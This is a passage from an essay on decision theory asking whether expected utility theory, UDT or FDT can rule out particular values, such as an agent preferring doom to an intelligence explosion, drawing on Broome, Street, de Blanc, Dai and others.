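The words "up for grabs" have caused confusion too. On the wiki entry's discussion page, a reader wrote in 2012 that the slogan had it backwards. Evidence and a prior fix what a person should believe, but people are free to have their own utility function, so surely it *is* up for grabs. Nesov replied that the utility function is like the prior, "part of the problem statement", and not something the agent can change. The reader meant that no theory dictates an agent's values, and Nesov meant that the agent doesn't get to pick them while solving the problem. The two views are compatible. (Agents that can rewrite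 their own goals raise a separate difficulty.)

### One theory for every agent

Nesov's phrase suggests a division of labour. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein look for an ideal procedure that would take a description of an environment and an agent within it, and identify the best action available to that agent. "Best" means best by a set of preferences given to the procedure along with the problem. They assume for simplicity that a utility function can represent these preferences, but say that the problems of decision theory arise however one encodes them.

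On this picture, agents want many different things, and a general theory of choice should work for all of these agents. A theory that accepted only approved goals would have no advice for an agent with other goals, although that agent still has to choose. It would also be useless for predicting what such an agent will do. Someone trying to stop the agent that prefers doom needs to know that it will choose policy B, and can work this out only by applying the theory to the agent's actual preference.

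Soares and Fallenstein also show that an agent's decision method can fail even when nothing is wrong with its preferences. A causal agent learns that it will soon face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and both would get 2. After the copying, it won't, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. If it hasn't rewritten itself by then, both defect and get 1. The agent's preferences stayed the same throughout, but its reasoning about the consequences of its choice changed. Fixing the failure means changing that reasoning, so Soares and Fallenstein conclude that giving a machine the right preferences is not enough.

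The main gap in FDT also concerns consequences. An FDT agent must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition. Filling the gap would give the agent better probabilities to multiply by its utilities, but it is hard to see how that alone could determine which utilities it should have.

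The weakness of the argument is that decision theory takes beliefs as inputs too. An agent may give a probability of 0.9 to the moon being made of cheese, and the expected utility formula will use that figure. The belief is still open to criticism, but the criticism comes from the theory of evidence, which is a separate subject. Nesov's comparison with priors supports the same point, since many philosophers think that some priors are unreasonable even though no observation produced them. So values could be inputs to decision theory and still be open to rational criticism from ethics, or from a wider theory of practical reason. The division of labour gives a good reason not to put the ban on preferring doom into decision theory, but it leaves open whether the ban is correct.

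Decision theory already excludes some agents. A person with circular preferences over tea, coffee and cocoa has no utility function, so the usual theory cannot identify a best drink for her. A critic may ask why, if the theory can exclude her, it should not also exclude an agent that prefers doom. The natural reply is that the agent that prefers doom still has a best policy, whereas she has no best option. This reply would justify excluding preferences only when they leave the theory unable to identify a best option.

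### An agent that wants not to maximise

Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* tests how far this neutrality can go, using a desire that need not involve any cycle. If an agent's only desire is to avoid maximising expected utility, all her options tie, so any choice maximises expected utility and her desire goes unfulfilled. Schwarz then adds an ordinary desire for apples and has her choose between an apple and a banana. Her desire to avoid maximising is stronger than her desire for the apple and independent of it.

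Let the apple be worth 1, the banana 0, and failing to maximise expected utility another 2. At least one of the fruits must have the highest expected utility, which leaves three possibilities:

| Suppose the maximising choice is | Apple is then worth | Banana is then worth | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| the apple alone | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | banana |
| the banana alone | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | apple |
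| either fruit | 1 | 0 | apple |

Every supposition about which fruit maximises expected utility leads to a contradiction. If only the apple does, the banana is better, because taking it satisfies the agent's stronger wish, which is not to maximise expected utility. If only the banana does, the apple is better, because it gives her both things she wants. If both do, neither satisfies the stronger wish, and the apple is better because it is the nicer fruit. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options seems to have no well-defined expected utility.

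He suspects that the wish can produce a contradiction without being stronger than her other desires. With only these two fruits, its strength does matter. If the apple were worth 3, it could be the only maximising choice, at 3 against 2 for the banana. But the contradiction returns if we replace the banana with a pear worth 2, because the wish is then worth more than the difference in value between the fruits. A weak wish not to maximise therefore causes a contradiction only when the options otherwise differ little in value.

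When the wish is her only desire, the theory still works, and she is in much the same position as someone who wants to draw a round square. But when she also likes apples, no assignment of utilities is consistent, so the theory gives no recommendation. UDT has the same problem, because a programmer cannot write a function that fits the description "add 2 if this choice fails to maximise the expected value of this very function."

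That limits the neutrality of expected utility theory, but a person may still be able to satisfy the desire not to maximise. Schwarz notes in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that an agent counts as maximising, on von Neumann's definition of utility, only if her preferences meet von Neumann's conditions. So a person could avoid maximising by having preferences that break those conditions, though she would then no longer have a utility function.

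The case also doesn't show that every decision theory excludes some desire. Alphabetical decision theory would always recommend the apple over the banana, whatever the agent wanted. An agent who mainly wanted to defy the theory would take the banana, without contradiction. The contradiction arises only when a theory's recommendations depend on the agent's values, because then adding the wish to disobey can change which option counts as disobedience. Expected utility theory is open to Schwarz's example because it takes values as given.

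Someone who dislikes the idea of being a maximiser may want something milder anyway, such as passing up the tastier fruit now and then. Expected utility theory can easily represent that preference. Suppose the apple gets 1 for taste, the banana gets 0, and whichever is less tasty gets an extra 2. Which fruit is less tasty doesn't depend on the calculation, so the banana's total is 2 and the apple's is 1. She maximises expected utility by taking the banana.

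## How far consistency requirements restrict what can be preferred

Humeans who require preferences to be consistent think that no preference is irrational on its own but that some combinations are. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome calls them moderate Humeans, and calls those who accept any combination extreme Humeans. He thinks the moderate position is unstable because a consistency requirement forbids nothing unless it is combined with a rule about which preferences make sense.

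### Maurice's holidays

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the argument step by step. It starts with Broome's example of a man called Maurice, who makes these choices:

| Offer | Maurice's choice |
|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering |

Maurice seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, which no utility function can represent. He answers that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down a mountaineering trip, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore counts four outcomes rather than three. All three of his choices maximise utility if we assign 3 to home having declined Rome, 2 to Rome, 1 to mountaineering and 0 to home having declined mountaineering.

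Redescribing outcomes like this is often reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who picks one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but he politely takes the small apple over the big one. His choices make sense because he cares about manners as well as fruit, and a description that mentions only the fruit leaves the manners out.

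Broome worries that anyone can redescribe the outcomes of any set of choices in this way. The woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea can say that tea when the alternative was coffee is a different outcome from tea when the alternative was cocoa, and likewise for the other drinks. Her three choices then compare six outcomes in three separate pairs, so her preferences no longer form a circle. A utility of 1 for the outcome she picks in each pair and 0 for the other represents these preferences. Transitivity, which the circle violated, no longer rules out any choice she could make.

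Transitivity regains some force only if redescription is limited, and Broome offers two ways to limit it. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requires indifference between any two that don't differ in such a way. Both rules require a judgment about which differences can justify a preference. Maurice avoids the charge of irrationality if looking like a coward is such a difference. Otherwise he is irrational, and it is also irrational to prefer staying at home uncriticised to staying at home and looking like a coward.

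Broome argues that a Humean can't accept either rule, because each condemns particular preferences regardless of what else the person prefers. He concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

### Humean replies

James Dreier, who thinks Humeans are broadly right about practical rationality, replied in 1996 that the answer depends on whether Maurice himself cares whether staying at home means turning down a mountaineering trip. His choices are rational if he does, and irrational if he hadn't noticed that they went in a circle or noticed and didn't mind. To test this, Dreier would ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home after declining Rome. With the utilities above, Maurice ranks staying at home higher, by 3 to 1, which shows that he distinguishes the two ways of staying at home.

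Nobody could offer Maurice that choice, because if he is choosing between home and mountaineering, staying home means declining mountaineering. Dreier asks about a preference that Maurice can have but can't act on, so the test avoids Broome's conclusion. Transitivity may allow every pattern of actual choices, but it still applies to the wider set of attitudes behind them.

Mamou objects that the test picks out the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she picks home over Rome. Her choices seem reasonable, yet she fails the test because she would rather ski than stay at home whatever else was on offer. A third traveller, Alanis, is also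 homesick in Rome but happens to pass the test, although the preference being tested has nothing to do with why she chooses as she does.

Dreier could respond by testing every distinction that an agent might draw. Mauricette would then pass, because she ranks Rome differently depending on whether home was available. Mamou objects that people would have to compare a great many impossible pairs before they could count as rational. This is a fair objection to the test as a practical procedure, but it does less damage to Dreier's main idea, that the agent's own concerns decide which outcomes are different. We can see that homesickness matters to Mauricette without comparing every pair.

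Mamou defends moderate Humeans in another way. Anyone who applies decision theory to a problem assumes that the description of the problem includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim this for both the list of three outcomes and the list of four. He is inconsistent if the first list is complete, but not if the second is. Decision theory can be applied to either list but doesn't determine which one is right, and Mamou says the same of moderate Humeanism. He thinks a separate theory of representation should choose the list, and he admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed in that theory.

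This answers the claim that transitivity is empty, because the requirement rules out some preferences once the list is fixed. But the Humean must then assume that there is a fact about what the agent cares about, independent of what would excuse its choices. For people, this assumption seems reasonable. If the tea drinker says she minds what the alternative was, but can't say why and never shows it in any other way, she is probably making it up.

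### Whole histories as outcomes

UDT's utility function is defined over complete execution histories, which record what the agent was offered as well as what it got. UDT therefore describes outcomes about as finely as possible, which makes Broome's problem acute.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines an argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise other agents could exploit them. Suppose an agent swaps an apple and a penny for a banana, the banana and a penny for a carrot, and the carrot and a penny for the apple it began with. It now has the same apple and three pence less, which looks like the standard penalty for circular preferences. But the agent may have got what it wanted each time, if it valued a banana above an apple at the first trade, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the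 third.

Bales describes a way to count any agent as maximising expected utility, whatever it does. We assign positive utility to its doing exactly those things and zero to everything else. So if we know only that a system maximises the expected value of some utility function, with no limits on which one, we cannot infer anything about what it will do.

The recipe works for UDT too. If an updateless agent assigns utility 1 to keeping its $100 when Omega asks for it and 0 to handing it over, it will refuse to pay, whatever would have happened had the coin landed the other way.

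The theory still constrains agents, even though the recipe shows that behaviour alone can't prove an agent inconsistent. An agent that has told us its values truthfully and completely can still be inconsistent. The agent that prefers doom, for example, makes a mistake by its own standards if it chooses policy A, unless its stated utilities left out something it cares about.

Bales concludes that expected utility theory yields predictions only if we first restrict the utility functions that the agent might have. The restrictions might come from studying how people train AI systems now, or from a general argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals. These restrictions describe what agents are likely to want, so an agent that wanted something else would be surprising but not irrational.

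Since 2025, some writers on AI safety have used the same freedom to argue that if a utility function can cover actions as well as results, a maximiser need not pursue its goal by every available means. For example, one could specify a trading program that gets 1 for copying a profit-maximising trader whenever that trader would act legally, 1 for making no trade whenever the trader would break the law, and 0 otherwise. This program maximises expected utility and stays within the law. These writers infer that the mathematics alone doesn't make advanced systems dangerous, and that the debate should be about which utility functions are easiest to train and most attractive to deploy. They acknowledge that the existence of a safe utility function is no evidence that training will find it.

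### An explosion described as "fast"

Suppose an agent prefers doom to an intelligence explosion only when someone calls the explosion "fast". When it is told that policy A brings a 0.4 chance of a fast explosion, it assigns that outcome a value of −1 and chooses policy B. When it is told that A brings a 0.4 chance of an explosion lasting eighteen months, it assigns that outcome a value of 0.5 and chooses A. If the two phrases refer to the same course of events, the agent changed its choice only because the wording changed.

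In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the experimenters described the same programmes by how many would die, most preferred the gamble to the certain death of 400. Mamou notes that we can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that they care only about how many live and die.

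A UDT agent can't make the simplest form of this mistake. Its utility function takes histories rather than descriptions of them, so an explosion with the same history gets the same utility whatever anyone calls it. But the wording can itself be part of the history. If an adviser says "fast" in one history and "eighteen months" in another, the agent can value the two differently under the formalism. To forbid that, we would need one of Broome's rules and the judgement that an adviser's choice of words is no reason to prefer extinction.

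Usually, "fast" refers to a real difference. Suppose the agent ranks an explosion that takes a century above doom, and doom above an explosion that takes eighteen months. These are three distinct outcomes in a consistent order. Broome's rules allow this order if the difference in speed can justify a preference, as it can when a slower explosion gives people time to adapt. They may forbid it if the two explosions differ only in speed.

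Even then, Broome's rules require only that the agent treat the two explosions alike. It could rank both above extinction or both below, so an agent that prefers extinction to every intelligence explosion, fast or slow, would comply. To condemn its preference, we would need to claim that extinction is worse, and a rule about which differences matter cannot establish that.

### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, raises the same question about dates. His preferences are easy to represent. We add up his future pains, leave out the ones that fall on a Tuesday, and rank his options by the total. Broome's rules would condemn this ranking if the day of the week can't justify a preference between two equally bad pains. (They would have nothing against a man who didn't care about pain on any day.)

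Sharon Street defends the hedonist in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks that what people have reason to do depends on their own evaluative attitudes, so what matters to a person is contingent. If someone's attitudes are coherent and Tuesday's agony doesn't matter to him, he has no reason to avoid it. On her view, the example persuades us partly because we haven't imagined such a man in enough detail, and once we do, he seems very strange but not mistaken.

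How far consistency requirements count against a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays depends on the details of the case. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, first considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes he regrets it. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves are then in conflict.

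On this reading, someone could exploit him. Suppose he is due to have a headache on Wednesday. On Monday he pays $1 to swap it for agony on Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he pays another $1 to swap back. He ends up with the original headache and $2 less. His preferences would therefore violate a requirement of consistency over time, although he can avoid the loss by refusing the first trade if he foresees the second.

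Now suppose that his indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. He has the sensation but doesn't mind it, and he never regrets the appointment. His preferences no longer conflict over time, but there is also much less reason to call him irrational, because a sensation he doesn't mind may not be agony. The example is most convincing when he suffers on Tuesday as anyone would, which is also when his preferences are least stable.

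Parfit's supporters can reply that the hedonist knows on Monday that he will suffer, and that this suffering gives him a reason to avoid it whether or not he will change his mind. They think some reasons don't depend on what he wants. Street denies this, and the example alone doesn't settle the disagreement. The consistency objection to the hedonist doesn't apply to the agent that prefers doom, because that agent's ranking need never change.

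### Utility functions that cannot be computed

Some restrictions on utility functions come from mathematics rather than from any view about reasons. Abram Demski's LessWrong post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* discusses the common assumption that an agent's utility function must be computable, meaning that a program could calculate the utility of any world to any desired accuracy. This assumption seems harmless, since an agent has to be able to use its own utility function.

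In Demski's counterexample, an agent gets utility 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible future as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads 0001 can stop and return 10. But if the string is all zeros, the program can never stop and return −10, because a 1 might still come later, so this utility function isn't computable.

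The same restriction affects an agent that wants there never to be an intelligence explosion and minds equally whenever one happens. If humanity goes on making gradual progress for ever, no finite stretch of history is enough to confirm that the agent got what it wanted. For its preferences to be computable, the agent would have to mind later explosions less. If an explosion in year *t* lowers utility by 1/2^*t*, for example, a program that checks only the first ten years can calculate the utility to within 0.001. The restriction applies equally to an agent that wants an explosion to happen eventually, so it doesn't favour either side of the dispute about doom.

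Demski thinks we should drop the assumption rather than the preference. He recommends a framework, due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns expected utilities directly to events and doesn't need to evaluate complete worlds. In the button case, the agent needs only a probability *p* that it will never press. The expected utility of waiting is then 10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p*, which the agent can calculate without reading an infinite string. If *p* is 0.5, waiting is worth 0 and pressing now is worth 10, so it presses. A reviewer of the post doubted both that anyone needs utility functions of this kind and that the framework handles them as easily as Demski suggests.

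### Unbounded utilities

Consistency axioms do limit how strongly an agent can prefer one thing to another. An agent might rank gradual progress above doom, and doom above the explosion, but dread the explosion so much that it would choose certain doom over any gamble between the other two, however small the chance of an explosion. No real-number utility for the explosion is low enough to represent this preference. If the explosion is worth −1,000,000, the agent will accept the gamble once the chance of gradual progress exceeds about 99.9999%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which concerns gambles between a better and a worse outcome, excludes this agent.

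Continuity is also the hardest axiom to defend. Bales points out that there are arguments meant to show that agents who violate the other axioms can be led into a certain loss, but that nobody has found one for continuity. The closest anyone has come is a case that may be extravagant but isn't a guaranteed loss, in which an agent who violates continuity would pay a fixed price, say a penny, to remove any chance of an explosion, whether one in ten or one in a trillion.

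A utility function can also cause trouble when every outcome has a finite value, if there is no ceiling on those values. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player receives a prize with a utility of 2^*n*. The expected utility is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit. The player should give up any finite prize for a chance to play, and whatever she then wins is finite, so she should give that up to play again.

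Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If the utility of a sum is its logarithm to base 2, a prize of $2^*n* has a utility of *n*, and the game has an expected utility of only 2, the same as $4 for certain. But raising the prizes to $2^(2^*n*) gives them utilities of 2^*n*, which makes the expected utility infinite again. Some version of the game has this problem for any utility function without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 2^20, or 1,048,576, the expected utility is 21.

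A sensible person might reply that nobody is going to offer her this game. Peter de Blanc proved that an agent may face the problem anyway, because of its own uncertainty about the world. His result is easiest to state in a version from 2007, where the agent chooses a number, the environment returns another number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. He assumes that:

- the agent gives some positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far;
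- these probabilities never fall below a positive lower limit that a program could calculate for each environment;
- the size of the agent's utilities, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, is at least as great as some computable function that has no ceiling.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every choice is undefined. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to an agent that repeatedly exchanges actions and observations with its environment. He called his assumptions in that paper plausible, with perhaps one exception.

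The sum fails because the prior includes programs that calculate a lower limit on their own probability and then return an outcome with enough utility to outweigh it. If the limit is one in a trillion, the program searches for an outcome whose utility is more than a trillion in size, and it finds one because utility has no ceiling. Multiplying the probability by the utility gives a term larger than 1. Other programs produce terms larger than 1,000 or a million in the same way, so the sum contains arbitrarily large terms and does not converge.

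De Blanc's result can apply to an updateless agent that starts with a positive weight on every computable world program. If the agent's utilities are unbounded in the way de Blanc describes, and its prior meets his condition, it has no best policy. In that case, the theory's mathematics excludes a kind of value without relying on any judgment about what is worth wanting.

What it excludes is a pattern of strengths, and any ranking of outcomes survives. We can squeeze every utility *U* into a bounded range by replacing it with *U*/(1 + |*U*|). The agent that prefers doom had utilities of 1, 0 and −1, which become 0.5, 0 and −0.5, in the same order. (It was never in danger, since three numbers always have a ceiling.)

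Squeezing utilities into a bounded range changes how agents respond to risk, and some people would object. A total utilitarian who values each happy life equally would take an even chance of 900 billion lives or none over a certainty of 100 billion, since the gamble's expected number of lives is 450 billion. If she instead values *n* billion lives at *n*/(*n* + 100), the certainty is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.45, so she declines it. To satisfy a requirement that utilities be bounded, she would have to give up a moral view that many people hold after careful thought, and she may well ask whether the fault lies somewhere other than in her values.

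The philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two options one state at a time, multiplying each difference in utility by its probability and adding up the results. If a second game pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game whatever the outcome, both have infinite expected utility, but the differences add up to 1 in favour of the second. The rule also settles the choice between policies A and B if each carries the same small chance of a St Petersburg game. The game cancels out, and the agent that prefers doom still chooses B by 0.3. But the rule doesn't help with de Blanc's theorem. The awkward programs can return an enormous utility for one choice and very little for another, so the sum of the differences also fails to converge.

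Another suggestion is to ignore very small probabilities. If we disregard any outcome less likely than one in a million, only the first 19 tosses count and the St Petersburg game is worth 19. But in a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is smaller than that, and one of them is certain to win. How much we ignore depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, the same difficulty that Maurice's holidays raised for transitivity.

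The remaining possibility is that the prior is at fault. The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing hypotheses on which one person's choice decides the fate of a vast number of others, since hardly anyone can be in that position. Dividing the probability of such a hypothesis by the number of people affected keeps the stakes from growing faster than the probability falls. Hanson's reason for the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's values, but it only covers utilities that grow with the number of people affected. To protect every agent with an unbounded utility function, we would have to reduce the probability of each environment according to how much that agent has at stake in it. Two agents with the same evidence would then disagree about how likely an environment was because they cared about different things.

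## Probabilities and utilities as one preference

UDT doesn't require an agent to separate how likely a world is from how good it would be. People usually treat these as separate questions, which is why a prior that depends on what an agent has at stake looks like a mistake. The utility function in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can cover several worlds together, so what an agent wants in one world may depend on what happens in another. Ordinary expected utility excludes such preferences through the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence condition, which requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

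### Caring about several worlds together

Suppose an agent has two world programs on its list and three policies to choose from (unrelated to the earlier policies with these letters). The numbers are utilities:

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 16 |

An ordinary agent gives world 1 a weight of *p* and world 2 a weight of 1 − *p*. Policy A is then worth 10*p*, B is worth 10(1 − *p*), and C is worth 4 whatever *p* is. Either *p* or 1 − *p* is at least a half, so A or B is always worth at least 5, and the agent never chooses C. An agent that multiplies each policy's payoffs in the two worlds does choose C. UDT allows this agent because U can be any function of the two histories.

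The example only works if the numbers are already utilities. If they are bars of chocolate, an ordinary agent might choose C too. If its utility is the square root of the number of bars and it gives the worlds equal weight, C is worth 2, and A and B are worth about 1.6 each. Multiplying positive numbers ranks options the same way as adding their logarithms, so an ordinary agent with logarithmic utilities would agree with the multiplying agent whenever every world yields something. The two disagree only if something else has fixed the utilities, such as the agent's attitude to gambles inside a single world.

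Suppose the agent tosses a coin in each world and follows A on heads and B on tails. It can expect 5 in each world, and the product is 25, so it prefers tossing the coin to any of the three policies. An ordinary agent never strictly prefers a coin toss between two policies to both of them, because the average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one.

*Geometric UDT* turns multiplication into a general rule, based on John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, works out how well it would do under each by simply updating on its observations, and picks the policy with the highest product of gains over that baseline. The discussion of *Geometric UDT* identifies a weakness when two hypotheses about value are exact opposites. Suppose one hypothesis counts an intelligence explosion as good, another counts it as equally bad, and a third counts some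 unrelated change as a gain of 5, while the first two are neutral on that change. The first two can't both gain, so the best available product is 0 × 0 × 5 = 0, the same as the baseline. The agent is therefore indifferent to the unrelated change, even though it is better under one hypothesis and no worse under the others.

### The three boxes

In the comments under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai gave a clearer case of a preference that ordinary expected utility excludes. Someone offers an agent three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange, chosen by a coin toss. The universe ends as soon as the agent has eaten, so no later meal can matter.

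| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | apple | apple |
| Second | orange | orange |
| Third, for a penny | apple | orange |

If an apple is worth *a* and an orange *o* however the coin lands, the third box is worth the average of *a* and *o*, minus a penny, so one of the free boxes is always better. An updateless agent can still choose the third box if it prefers that the two worlds contain different fruits.

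Dai then noticed that he had slightly overstated the case. An ordinary agent could like apples better after heads and oranges better after tails, and would then pay for the third box. But it would rank an opaque box with the reverse contents last. Independence forbids preferring both opaque boxes to both transparent ones. Preferring the third box to an apple either way means preferring an orange to an apple after tails, while preferring the reversed box to an orange either way means preferring an apple to an orange after tails.

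Several commenters thought ordinary utility functions could handle the case, since people often like a varied diet. Another suggested that a Nintendo game is worth having only with a Nintendo. Both examples combine things within one world, and a utility function over whole histories can represent them easily. But Dai's agent wants variety across two worlds, even though it will eat only one piece of fruit in each.

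His reason for taking such preferences seriously comes from *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a post he wrote about two months before proposing UDT. In a game he added to the post, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives A to the original and B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. If exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one, pressing A or B leaves a 50% chance that neither of you is protected, while pressing C guarantees that one of you is. You can't assign a utility to "I get vaccine A" alone here, because its value depends on what the other person gets.

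Both people in the vaccine game exist, so it makes sense to care about the combination, but the coin in the fruit case lands only one way. Dai explained the appeal of independence by asking why other possible worlds should matter "if only one possible world is actual". Nesov replied under the post that independence fails for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents will exist, and each can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other wants. Before the toss, the expected amount of what each agent wants is 0.5 units if both produce what they want themselves, and 1.5 units if both produce what the other wants.

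Nesov's trade is a good reason to choose whole policies, but it doesn't require an unusual utility function. The two agents gain on an ordinary average, and so does an agent that pays Omega in the counterfactual mugging. In these cases a choice in one world affects another. In the fruit case, the agent cares about the combination itself. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on whether the other world is in some sense real.

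If such preferences are allowed, it may be unclear whether an agent prefers doom to an intelligence explosion. Suppose it prefers an explosion to doom in each of two worlds, but would hate for both to have one. It then prefers doom in world 2 if world 1 has an explosion, and an explosion in world 2 if world 1 doesn't. A theory that forbade "preferring doom" would have to specify what was happening in the other world.

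### Priors as degrees of caring

Dai remarked that an agent who pays for the third box can't be said to have a belief about which world is real. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), he asked what a prior means even for agents with ordinary preferences, and listed four possible answers. The first is that one world is real and the prior expresses beliefs about which one. The second is that all possible worlds are real and the prior expresses beliefs about which one the agent is in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others. The fourth is that all are real and the prior measures how much the agent cares about each.

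Dai found something arbitrary in every answer. A prior is supposed to describe complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information that must have come from somewhere. He leaned towards the last answer because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. *What does “probability” really mean?*, a 2022 LessWrong question, says many people there seem to prefer this reading, though its author had reservations.

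Probabilities and utilities can be read as one preference because expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility and uses only the product. A commenter under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* gave the example of someone who likes bananas twice as much as apples and is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. She would also be indifferent if she liked bananas five times as much and put the chance at 20%. More generally, we can triple the weight of a world relative to the others and divide every utility in it by three without changing any of the agent's choices.

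That affects any attempt to forbid a utility function. Suppose an agent must decide whether to stop AI research, and stopping would lead to doom. Continuing would lead to gradual progress in world 1 and to a fast explosion in world 2. The agent gives the worlds weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It values gradual progress at 1, doom at 0 and the explosion at −3. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6 and stopping is worth 0, so it stops.

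Suppose a theory forbids valuing an explosion below −1. With the same weights, continuing would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the agent would have to continue. But it can obey the rule and still stop by changing the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, which makes continuing worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. To prevent this, the theory would have to forbid the new weights too, so banning a utility function would also mean banning a prior. By the same reasoning, someone who says that a decision theory must take values as given may have to let it take priors as given too.

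The agent can't hide every preference in its prior this way. Weights are never negative, so changing them can't reverse the order of two outcomes in the same world. If the theory required the agent to value the explosion at 0.5, continuing would beat stopping whatever the weights. By changing its prior, the agent can easily evade a limit on how much it may dread an explosion, but not a requirement to rank an explosion above doom.

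### Evidence and simplicity

The obvious objection to the caring reading is that evidence and simplicity constrain priors but not values. A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether creationists and atheists would then differ only in taste. He wrote that if he could choose any prior, he would pick a "wishful thinking" prior that favoured worlds where everything turns out as he likes.

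Dai answered that people don't choose how much they care about each world, any more than they choose to assign infinite utility to everything. The commenter cares about worlds where things can go wrong, so he has reason to act well in them. Dai also asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if someone proved to him that all possible worlds are real. If not, he already cares more about simple worlds than about worlds that match his wishes. The commenter called this a good point and said he would have to think about it.

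Evidence works in much the same way whether the weights express belief or concern. Suppose one agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a world where a coin lands heads 80% of the time and 0.1 to a world where it lands tails 80% of the time, and a second agent has these weights reversed. Ten heads in a row are about a million times as likely in the first world as in the second, so under an updateless policy both agents will bet on heads after seeing them. In a comment on Dai's other post, Nesov added that observation changes the agent's knowledge, while the prior and the utility function stay fixed.

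However, while evidence brought together the choices of the two agents, who started far apart, no run of coin tosses will reconcile an agent whose final preference is for doom with one whose final preference is for the explosion. Dai suggested a related reason why evolution may have favoured people with similar priors. If two people share a prior and trust each other, one can accept the other's conclusion without working through all the evidence again.

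Evidence can't remove every strange prior, though. A wishful thinker could put nearly all his weight on worlds that have looked ordinary so far but will start granting wishes tomorrow, and everything he remembers would fit them. The usual reply is that such worlds are needlessly complicated. One way to measure this is to write each world as a computer program and halve its weight for every extra binary digit. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If a world takes 20 fewer digits in one language than in another, its weight before rescaling is about a million times greater. Dai also raised this problem, asking where the information about which machine to use would have come from.

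Requiring a prior to favour simplicity restricts only beliefs if the prior expresses belief. If the prior instead expresses how much an agent cares about each world, the same rule requires agents to care more about simple worlds, and so restricts what they value. Someone who accepts this second reading and thinks every rational agent must favour simplicity therefore already accepts that rationality restricts values. They could still reject a ban on preferring doom, but not by arguing that rationality never restricts values.

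### A single choice of policy

Arguments for having a utility function usually compare several choices, such as a series of trades in which someone with circular preferences loses money. In December 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant wrote on LessWrong that maximising expected utility is a mistake. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) recounts that he thought every argument for it assumed that agents stop caring about the worlds their observations rule out, whereas updateless agents continue to care about them.

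A participant in the discussion asked whether this was only a dispute about words, since UDT has a utility function even without independence. Nesov replied by asking where that function comes from. Roughly, his argument is this:

1. The consistency arguments for expected utility require an agent to make choices in many situations, so that the choices can agree or conflict.
2. An updateless agent chooses one policy, in one situation, before it has observed anything.
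3. A single choice has no other choice to conflict with.
4. So consistency gives the agent no reason to rank policies by expected utility, and its favourite policy could be anything.

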